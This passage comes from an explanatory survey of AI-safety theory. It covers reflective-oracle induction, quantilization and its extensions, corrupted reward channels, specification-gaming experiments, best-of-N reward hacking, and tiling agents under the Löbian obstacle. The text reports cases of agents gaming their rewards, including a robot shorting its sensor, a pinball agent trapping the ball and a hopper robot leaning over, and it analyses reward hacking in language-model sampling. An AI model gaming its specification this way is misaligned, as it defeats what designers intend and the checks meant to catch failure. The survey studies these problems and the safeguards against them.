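The most recent extension is *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026). Damini Kusum wrote it, mentored by Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, during a fellowship with PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other fields into AI safety. It counts as outside work under the rule used here, although Wyeth's role links it closely to the earlier papers.

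Suppose that in a long string of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original method can fail to do so. They chose the odd bits based on the method's own forecasts, which none of the computable hypotheses it considers can reproduce.

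With a reflective oracle, hypotheses can use the predictor's forecasts. Kusum considers a hypothesis that is certain of each even bit and copies the predictor's forecast for each odd one. This hypothesis is in the class, so the predictor can never do much worse than it does. In symbols,

ln(1/p₂) + ln(1/p₄) + ln(1/p₆) + … ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where p₂, p₄ and so on are the probabilities that the predictor gives to the correct even bits, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, and C is a constant. Each term is at least ln 2 if the predictor gives the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most K + C times. The probabilities must also tend to 1, or the sum would grow without limit.

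Kusum extended the argument to rules that specify only a range of probabilities for the next bit. This settles a question about random patterns for reflective predictors. Lattimore and colleagues had asked the question about Solomonoff's method, for which it remains open. Kusum also showed that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, using a smooth yes-or-no test from Garrabrant and colleagues. Calibration is easier here than for a logical inductor because the predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next. It is still unknown whether one can reconstruct every hypothesis in the class from the standard predictor's forecasts, but Kusum built a special predictor for which this is possible.

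### Does the result apply only to agents with unlimited computation?

No physical agent can consult a reflective oracle, and Leike and colleagues called their solution purely theoretical. They hoped that the limit-computable version would lead to practical methods, but it seems a weak reason for hope because the tables of answers don't show when any answer is final. Ten years later, none of the papers that extend their work contains such a method.

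Fallenstein and colleagues had defended the idealization differently, arguing that economists and statisticians already rely on perfect Bayesian reasoners, and that it is useful to know which of a real agent's problems come from limited computing power and which from being part of the world it reasons about. This defence is stronger because two programs playing Matching Pennies cannot predict each other even with unlimited time, so a theory of mutual prediction has to deal with that difficulty as well as with limited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues use their own ideal agent in a similar way, as a model for AI systems that predict actions and observations together.

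A more serious objection is that all the agents must share one oracle. The choice of oracle can decide which equilibrium they play, so this assumes that they have already partly coordinated. Wyeth and colleagues accept that the assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is more natural for Self-AIXI, which uses the oracle to predict its own behaviour, and Wyeth and colleagues expect that the world around such an agent need not use an oracle at all. The reflective universal inductor still requires the assumption, since all the programs in a universe consult the same oracle, built on the same prior.

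## How does quantilization limit optimization, and who extended the result?

An agent with a reflective oracle picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is risky if the people who wrote its utility function left something out. Jessica Taylor, who also worked on the oracles at MIRI, gave the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function does not count the harm of causing a crash. She proposed a milder rule, quantilization, in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised her paper before the workshop. Quantilization is a precise version of an older idea, satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough.

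### Picking from the top tenth

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a utility function and a fraction q. The base distribution gives the probability of each action under a trusted source, such as a person doing the same job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, measured by probability rather than by number of actions.

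For example, suppose q is 0.1 and a person would take the best-looking action 5% of the time, the next best 3% and the third best 4%. The quantilizer multiplies these probabilities by ten, starting from the top, until they total 100%. It takes the best-looking action with probability 50%, the next best with probability 30%, and the third with the remaining 20% instead of 40%. It never takes any other action.

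If q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent becomes a maximizer that picks the best-looking action the trusted source would ever take.

Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost of action a that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

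Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. Suppose one in every thousand trades a human trader picks crashes the market, and a crash costs 10 units. The trader's expected cost is 0.01. In the worst case, the trades that cause crashes also have the highest estimated profit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then picks one of them one time in a hundred, for an expected cost of 0.1, while a maximizer picks one every time, for a cost of 10. The bound holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous or that crashes are possible.

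### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a particular sense. Take all the rules for choosing an action whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for every possible non-negative cost function. The q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of them all. The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. The hidden cost might fall on that action alone, and then the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost. So a rule with the guarantee can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.
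2. Under that limit, the way to get the most utility is to give the best-looking action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the quantilizer.

In the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter called this theorem the important part of the work, since the general idea of keeping an agent close to a safe way of behaving is common. The commenter thought the theorem applies when a safe way of behaving is easy to specify and it is hard to say anything about the cost except that it is never negative.

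The theorem depends on four assumptions. The hidden part of the utility can only be a loss. The base distribution is safe enough that 1/q times its expected cost is tolerable. The cost depends only on the action, so an action does no more harm when a machine takes it than when a person does. The agent chooses only once.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The last assumption fails for most useful agents. If an agent quantilizes each of six decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one action limits the increase to a factor of ten, but then the agent can improve only a little on each decision.

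Quantilizing each decision separately would be safe if the costs of different decisions added up, but Taylor showed why this is dangerous to assume. In Taylor's example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. Its base distribution is a fair coin, so no single move is ever more than twice as likely as it is under that distribution. Another computer records the moves as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. Together the moves can spell out a malicious program, even though each one looks harmless on its own.

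A different problem arises if ordinary actions have large hidden effects, some very good and some very bad, that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer may multiply the bad effects by 1/q without keeping the good ones.

Demski and Garrabrant liked that quantilization can make a whole class of actions safe without anyone having to trust each action in it. But they thought the approach risky, because lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly quite suddenly. In the trading example, every cut in q raises the estimated profit, but at q = 0.001 the agent crashes the market every time.

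They also doubted that quantilizers would tile, since a quantilizer that builds another agent has no special reason to make it a quantilizer. Taylor's partial answer was that a satisficer might well build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to get a good enough result, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if the trusted source rarely would. This makes one kind of bad successor unlikely, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to preserve its own design.

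In a September 2015 forum post, Taylor asked whether some weaker condition on costs would let an agent quantilize its decisions one at a time and still rule out cases like the malicious program. Taylor also asked when ordinary behaviour has a high hidden cost, how to build classifiers that refuse to judge unfamiliar examples, and what an organisation could achieve with such a cautious agent. The first question is close to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because it has a known failure to avoid and a known theorem to improve on.

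### Corrupted rewards

The first outside extension of quantilization came from the Australian National University and DeepMind. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward when the reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

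They first proved that no agent can solve this problem in general. If any reward might be false in any way, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Every agent's worst-case shortfall is then at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

So they assumed that only a limited number of situations, or states, give false rewards. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states give a reward below δ. Even under these conditions, an agent that maximizes its observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. So can an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximizes its estimate of the true reward.

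Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If a fraction x of all states is corrupt, the argument runs as follows:

1. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states meets the threshold.
2. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most x/(1 − δ).
3. Otherwise the agent really does receive at least δ, so its expected true reward is at least δ · (1 − x/(1 − δ)).
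4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √x, which guarantees an expected true reward of (1 − √x)².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guarantee is about 0.94 out of 1. The second line is Taylor's bound with a uniform base distribution, because choosing from a fraction 1 − δ of the states makes a corrupt state at most 1/(1 − δ) times as likely. The paper sets up the problem in a new way, though, because it assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states instead of a trusted person. It therefore belongs at step 3 on the scale from passing mention to exemplar.

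Everitt and colleagues explained why the agent has to choose among states. Suppose one door leads to a state with a real reward of nearly 1, and a hundred others lead to the same corrupt state, which displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. An agent that chooses at random among doors almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that chooses at random among states has an even chance of avoiding it. Choosing at random among high-reward plans isn't enough either, because most of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore requires each plan to get its reward from a separate set of states. This version isn't practical as it stands because it needs an estimate of every possible plan's value. Its guarantee is also much weaker.

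They tested the simple agent on a small grid of tiles. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes observed reward except for occasional random moves, and softmax is a version that chooses more randomly.

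| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent did far better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run because it sometimes settled on the corrupt tile. Its score with one goal tile and a high threshold was oddly poor, since choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would earn about 0.45. The program therefore seems to have done worse than the theorem's agent would. The theorem's guarantee did not cover this grid anyway, because most of the tiles gave very little reward.

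Everitt and colleagues ended with seven open questions, four of them about quantilization. They asked for an efficient agent that keeps the guarantee, a way to adjust δ during learning, a version that works with infinitely many states, and a stronger bound when the agent can also check rewards from other states. These are good problems for a newcomer because each starts from a definition and a theorem that someone could try to improve.

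### Carey's theory and experiments

Ryan Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) did the most to develop Taylor's idea. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designer did not want. Carey wrote the paper at Oxford but had earlier worked at MIRI, so it counts as an inside extension under the rule used here.

Carey splits an agent's true performance into the stated reward and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. People demonstrate the task, and the average implicit reward of their demonstrations is at least −k for some small k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention something important but will usually do it right when showing how. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be:

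- If it can be very bad but never better than some limit c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. This extends Taylor's result, in which c is 0.
- If it can be very good but never worse than some limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the stated reward or imitating the demonstrators. A quantilizer in between the two does no better.
- If there is no limit either way, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

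Raising the limit c has a drastic effect even in the first case. A quantilizer's implicit reward is, on average, at least

−k/q − (1/q − 1) · c.

With q = 0.1, k = 0.01 and c = 0, this is −0.1, as in the trading example. With c = 1 it is −9.1. This can happen if nine tenths of the demonstrators' actions each bring a hidden gain of 1 and the other tenth each bring a hidden loss of 9.1. The average is −0.01, which looks harmless, but a quantilizer might always choose from the losing tenth. This quantifies Taylor's worry about large effects that cancel out, and it seems a serious limitation for any agent whose ordinary actions have far-reaching consequences.

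Carey also criticised the usual ways of combining imitation with optimization, which maximize a weighted sum of the two. When actions are continuous, such a method picks a single action that the demonstrators had zero probability of taking. All the hidden cost might fall on that action, so the possible loss has no limit.

He then built three test environments by changing the rewards in existing simulations.

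| Environment | What the agent tries to maximize | What the designer wants | Demonstrations | Reward-maximizing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | 901 | SARSA |
| Hopper-RR | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Moving forward without falling | 3,835 | PPO |
| Video Pinball-RR | The game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Rainbow |

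The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand, Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper demonstrations in about four hours, and the pinball games came from a public dataset. To make a quantilizer, Carey kept the top fraction q of the demonstrations by stated reward and trained a neural network to copy them. He wrote that q ranged from 0.125 to 0.5, but reported results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The baselines were a network that copied all the demonstrations and one of three standard reinforcement learning agents, each trained to maximize the stated reward.

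The reinforcement learning agents gamed the specification in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Quantilizers got a higher true reward than these agents every time.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because trapping the ball there could only lower the true reward, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper.

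Carey gave two reasons why practice might differ from theory. The quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the behaviour it copies. Both problems get worse as q falls. At q = 0.01, about 38 demonstrations are left in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball, which is very little data for training a network. The results don't contradict Taylor's theorem, which is about the worst possible hidden cost and implies little about three particular games. But they give an engineer who already has good demonstrations little reason to do anything more complicated than copy them.

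In a forum post in February 2019, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far and tried to explain why the field had paid it so little attention. He thought researchers were unclear about which formal problem it solves that other algorithms don't. His framework was an answer to that question, but it doesn't seem to have helped much. The clearest later use is in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which includes quantilization among the decision rules it studies. The paper replaces Taylor's and Carey's definitions with a single formula that divides probability among tied actions in proportion to the base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the same formula. This use is step 2 on the scale, because the results on quantilizers need the definition but are not attempts to improve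 quantilizers.

### Best-of-N sampling

Meanwhile, machine learning researchers were using a method very similar to quantilization without calling it that. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt. A reward model, trained to predict how much people will like an answer, scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-N as widely used and effective in practice.

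Best-of-N has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y on a single try. The user can see y only if at least one of the N tries produced it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound. So

P(the user sees y) ≤ N · p(y).

No answer becomes more than N times as likely, no matter how bad the reward model is. By the same argument as before, the expected value of any non-negative hidden cost grows by at most a factor of N. With N = 10, the guarantee is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

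Best-of-n sampling and quantilization still choose differently. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) work with an answer's percentile u, from 0 to 1, which ranks its score among everything the model might write. Best-of-n changes the likelihood of an answer at percentile u by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which rises smoothly to n at u = 1. A quantilizer's factor is 0 up to the threshold and 1/q above it. On average, best-of-10 returns an answer at about the 91st percentile, and a 0.1-quantilizer returns one at the 95th. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to match that, which weakens its guarantee from at most 10 times the base model's expected harm to at most 19 times. This is expected from Taylor's theorem that no other rule with the same guarantee does better than a quantilizer.

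A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested building a quantilizer from a language model by estimating the score at the chosen percentile, then drawing answers until one beats it. The commenter described best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, as simpler and almost as good. Both methods need about 1/q samples per answer to choose from the top fraction q, which is practical for q = 0.1 but not for q = one in a billion.

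### What the best-of-N papers prove

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the answers changes direction at most once as n grows. It can keep improving, keep getting worse, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall reward hacking. It happens when the reward model is a good guide among poor answers but misleading among the highest-scoring ones.

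Suppose, for example, that an answer's true quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 5% of answers by score are worthless. A randomly chosen answer has an average quality of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, but best-of-50 lowers it to 0.07, because about 92% of the time at least one of the 50 answers is in the worthless group. The union bound limits the chance of a worthless answer to 20% for best-of-4, close to the true figure of about 19%. For best-of-50 the bound is 250%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

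Since there is at most one peak, it is easy to search for. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best n using a set of answers that have both reward model scores and true scores. They also tuned a softer version of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n answers but favours those with higher scores. In one experiment with 60,000 answers from a small language model, they made the reward model misleading only for the top 5%. The softer version beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50.

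Audrey Huang and colleagues had found best-of-N suboptimal when the reward model's scores are close to the true ones on average. Sriraman and Block replied that for most writing tasks, nobody observes true scores and people only say which of two answers they prefer. If the reward model usually agrees with people about pairs of typical answers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for winning such comparisons. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, so Sriraman and Block added a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the original model. They proved that this version's performance does not decline as N grows.

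Sriraman and Block base their penalty on the E_M-divergence, which adds up the amounts by which a method's probabilities exceed M times the original model's. It is zero exactly when no answer becomes more than M times as likely, which is the condition that defines Taylor's guarantee, with M in place of 1/q. They prefer a measure that tolerates some excess because a strict limit is unrealistic for long texts. Two language models may differ slightly at every word, and the differences multiply over hundreds of words. Taylor's trading program, which made a million separate moves, had the same problem.

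### Does reinvention count as uptake?

Khalaf and colleagues list 76 references, none of them to Taylor's paper, Everitt and colleagues' or Carey's. They trace best-of-n to work from 2020 and 2021 on summarisation and on answering questions with a web browser. Carey reported a similar case from 2017, in which Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization as a way of planning with a learned model of the world, without analysing in much detail why it worked.

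Keeping the best few percent of a sample is also older than Taylor's paper. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, from 2013, concerns an established search method that tries many solutions, keeps a top percentage, makes new solutions like those and repeats. The repetition removes the safety property, because each round can multiply a solution's probability by another factor of 1/q. Taylor contributed the reason to select only once and the proof that doing so is the best way to limit an unknown cost.

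Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged quantilizers unlikely to be worthwhile, because they would restrict an agent's planning and execution across the board and greatly reduce its performance. Best-of-N is popular despite this judgement, but the two views start from different baselines. Choosing the best of ten answers improves on a plain language model, while choosing at random from the top tenth of what a person might do would reduce the performance of a powerful agent that could search for the best plan. Best-of-N also limits risk only relative to the model that writes the answers, so its guarantee offers no reassurance if that model is already dangerous.

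Another obstacle is that drawing many samples is not the same as training a model to be a quantilizer. When a reader asked about Taylor's paper in an exchange in Forethought's newsletter, the reply described how to train one as an open problem. GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

The scale used here measures whether Taylor's work served other people as a model, so reinvention doesn't count as uptake. Best-of-N would be exactly the same if Taylor had never written her paper, so it does not reach even step 1, although the mathematics of quantilization has probably had more practical use than that of any of the other four results. People who arrived at the method independently had other models. Their independence is some evidence that the idea is natural and useful, and it also suggests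 why few people needed to learn it from her.

They might still have learned something from reading Taylor. HedgeTune needs a sample of true scores to find a safe n, so it can guard only against faults that someone can measure. Taylor's bound needs no such scores and covers harms nobody has thought of, provided the original model rarely causes them.

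## What keeps an agent from trusting its successor, and who extended the tiling results?

An agent that acts only on proofs, unlike a quantilizer, has a reason to want a successor of its own kind, but it can't prove in general that such a successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The title compares agents that build similar successors to floor tiles of the same shape laid side by side. According to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the draft ran to about 20,000 words and assumed a strong mathematical background. Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz, who later worked on FairBot, had helped refine it at a MIRI workshop in November 2012.

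Demski and Garrabrant describe tiling as the problem of an agent that wants to be sure it can trust its future selves, so the successor need not be a separate machine. They discuss it alongside the problem of a person who wants to build a trustworthy AI system, and they mention a harder version in which the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

### The Löbian obstacle, step by step

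An agent usually builds a successor because the successor will be cleverer or will face situations its builder can't foresee, so the agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance. MIRI's researchers called the problem of reasoning reliably about a successor without predicting its actions in detail "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who doubted that anyone could foresee what a much more intelligent being would do. Soares and Fallenstein made it one of four topics under the design of highly reliable agents, along with world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

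Suppose that agent A controls the valves on a chemical tank. It opens a valve only after finding a proof, in a formal system T, that doing so won't make the tank overflow. A can hand the valves over to B, a faster controller that follows the same rule and searches for proofs in the same system. Let φᵥ be the sentence "if B opens valve v, the tank does not overflow". To approve B, A has to prove φᵥ for every valve v, and it tries to do so from B's code:

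1. B opens valve v only if it has found a proof of φᵥ. So T proves "if B opens v, then □φᵥ".
2. If B doesn't open v, φᵥ is true by default. If B does open v, φᵥ has a proof. So A needs only to get from □φᵥ to φᵥ.
3. A doesn't know which valves B will open, so it needs □φᵥ → φᵥ for every v.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φᵥ → φᵥ, then T already proves φᵥ.

T would therefore have to prove φᵥ for every valve, including one that floods the tank. B would find that proof too and could then open the valve, in which case T would have proved a falsehood. So A can approve B only if it can prove φᵥ for each valve without relying on the fact that B checks for proofs, which was the whole reason to trust B.

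A could ask B for each proof and check it line by line, but then B saves A very little work. The mathematician Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, pointed out how odd this is. A knows that the proof will pass, because B reasons correctly in the same system, but still has to check all of it. The same can happen with A's own reasoning. A may have a short proof that φ is provable, while the proof of φ itself is astronomically long, and A can't act on φ without the long proof.

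### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way around Löb's theorem is a chain of ever weaker systems. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provable in T₀. T₂ does the same for proofs in T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve one that reasons in T₀, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because each system proves the soundness only of those below it. But an agent that starts in T₁₀₀ can have only a hundred generations of successors. The last of them reasons in plain Peano arithmetic and can't approve another in this way. Adding infinitely high levels doesn't help, because any path down from such a level reaches the bottom in finitely many steps.

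They also described constructions in which the successors don't get weaker. In Herreshoff's, roughly, each system in an endless sequence trusts the next, and none of them can rule out that the sequence stops somewhere. Benja Fallenstein's, called parametric polymorphism, is easier to follow in a slightly simplified form. T now has a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number, and for every φ it has the axiom

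if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

Whatever T proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose A's goal is to keep the tank from overflowing for κ days, starting today. A checks today's actions itself and hands over to B tonight. B acts only if T proves that the tank is safe for κ days starting tomorrow. By the rule above, A can conclude that the tank is safe for κ − 1 days starting tomorrow. Adding today gives the κ days A had to prove. B reasons in the same system as A, so it can approve a successor in the same way, and so on without end.

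This is consistent, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything T proves is true for κ = 0. The axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, so everything T proves is true for κ = 1, and so on upwards. T can't carry out this whole argument about itself. It can't prove κ > 0 either, since that would bring back □φ → φ for ordinary sentences, and with it the problem caused by Löb's theorem.

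The drawback is that A can prove safety only for a number of days that nobody can specify. This suits goals of the form "nothing bad happens for a while" but is awkward for goals that require something to happen eventually. Yudkowsky found a second problem with such goals in 2013, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that somebody presses a button, today or later, and trusts its successors completely. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved that somebody will press it later, so it doesn't need to press the button today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

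Parametric polymorphism avoids this trap bluntly. The agent has to prove that somebody will press the button within κ days, and since κ might be 0, the only safe course is to press it now. Fallenstein and Nate Soares presented the two problems together in 2014. In the logical model they studied, a naive agent either puts off an important task forever or can't justify even an obviously safe change to itself.

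### Trust with probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz gave up certainty instead, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent language as rich as arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his co-authors showed that a system can assign probabilities to its own sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. Their reflection principle is that, for any fractions a and b,

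if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.7. The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem of the kind later used to prove that reflective oracles exist.

The limits matter when a sentence refers to itself. Let λ be "the probability of λ is less than 1". If P(λ) were below 1, say 0.7, the system would be certain that P(λ) is less than 1. It would then be certain of λ, so P(λ) would be 1, a contradiction. P(λ) must therefore be 1, which makes λ false even though the system is certain of it. The system is also certain that P(λ) is above 0.999, and above any other fraction less than 1, so its error about P(λ) is smaller than any positive fraction.

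This approach gives up exactness and computability, since no program can calculate its probabilities. It also lacks a theory of action. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that a version of the procrastination paradox comes back. Logical inductors, which came later, are computable and have a high-probability kind of trust in their future opinions, but that result doesn't cover an agent that builds another agent either.

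### Thresholds, and the work that stayed close to MIRI

Most of the 2013 results cover only agents that aim at a threshold. Such an agent takes any action it can prove will reach its goal and doesn't look for a better one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew this was a serious limit. An agent that maximizes has to show that no other option is better, and it can't easily compare its options with whatever a cleverer successor will come up with.

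Two of MIRI's own follow-ups relaxed this a little. In a paper with Fallenstein, Soares proved that some proof-based agents tile if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. Building on that proof in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that causal graphs (diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects) with a specific structure are one such environment. He also simplified the conditions for a tiling "meliorizer", an agent that changes its default plan only for one it can prove is better.

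Later work dropped the assumption that agents reason by proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gave basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. Demski is a former MIRI researcher, so the team counts as mixed. Otherwise the discussion mostly stayed on forums. The reference page *Tiling Agents* lists later posts from 2014, 2018 and 2024.

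### Trust inside a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, worked on the problem in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is a logic used in several proof assistants, which are programs like Lean. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted users of one of these assistants, HOL4, to be able to infer φ from "φ is provable".

To do this, they added an assumption that a large cardinal exists, meaning an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. Inside HOL, they used the cardinal to build a mathematical universe in which the rules of HOL hold, so everything HOL proves is true there. They then showed how to make φ mean the same inside the universe as outside it, so that a provable φ is true.

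This is the same chain of systems, since HOL with the large cardinal trusts HOL without it, and each further step of trust requires another cardinal. Assuming infinitely many such cardinals, they implemented a relative of Fallenstein's κ, which they called model polymorphism and intended for verifying systems that replace themselves. The extension is mixed, and it reaches step 3 on the scale because the argument had to take a new form. It seems to be the closest the tiling programme has come to running software, though the software implements only the step from provability to truth, not the agents.

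### Weaver's reply

Weaver's December 2013 paper is the clearest outside extension of the tiling results. He had a US National Science Foundation grant, and he thanked the participants in a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic held that month.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a formal system could have a property called reflective coherence. Suppose the system proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". Must it then prove "for every n, A(n)"? Weaver showed that no consistent system containing Peano arithmetic, with axioms that a program can list, has this property. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". For each n, the system can argue as follows:

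1. If n is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, so A(n) is provable.
2. If n is the code of such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, so again A(n) is provable.

The system therefore proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". If it were reflectively coherent, it would also prove "for every n, A(n)". That statement means that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency.

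He then suggested changing what permits an agent to act. One could let it act on φ as soon as it proves □φ. That would handle B's reports but not every case, because A might prove "φ, or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Intuitively, that should be enough for A to act, since φ is true in both cases. Deleting every □ from the sentences A proves doesn't work, because it turns some true sentences into false ones.

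Weaver's solution is a further predicate, "assertible", meaning that a perfect justification exists. He had already worked out its logic elsewhere, and it follows these rules among others:

- From φ, one may infer that φ is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible.
- From "φ is assertible", one may not infer φ.
- A sentence about assertibility need not be either true or false, so one can't assume that it is one or the other.

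Adding an axiom that the system's other axioms are assertible lets the system prove that all its theorems are assertible, by working through any proof line by line. An agent that may act on "φ is assertible" can then act on B's report that it has proved φ. It can also act on "φ, or φ is provable", because φ is assertible in either case.

Weaver proved that the scheme is safe in the sense that, if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that such a sentence is assertible, and so on for any number of repetitions. The repetitions matter because each generation adds one. If B acts on "φ is assertible", A learns only that "φ is assertible" is itself assertible.

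A never reaches the conclusion it originally wanted, "the tank will not overflow", only "it is assertible that the tank will not overflow". Its designers have to decide from outside the system that this is good enough. Weaver's negative answer is step 2 on the scale, since he needed Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's definition. He took the problem from them and the method for solving it from his earlier work.

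### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge

Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) brought the obstacle into epistemic logic, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe what agents know and believe. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has the axioms "if I know φ, then φ is true" and "if I don't know φ, I know that I don't", which together imply "if I know φ, I know that I know it".

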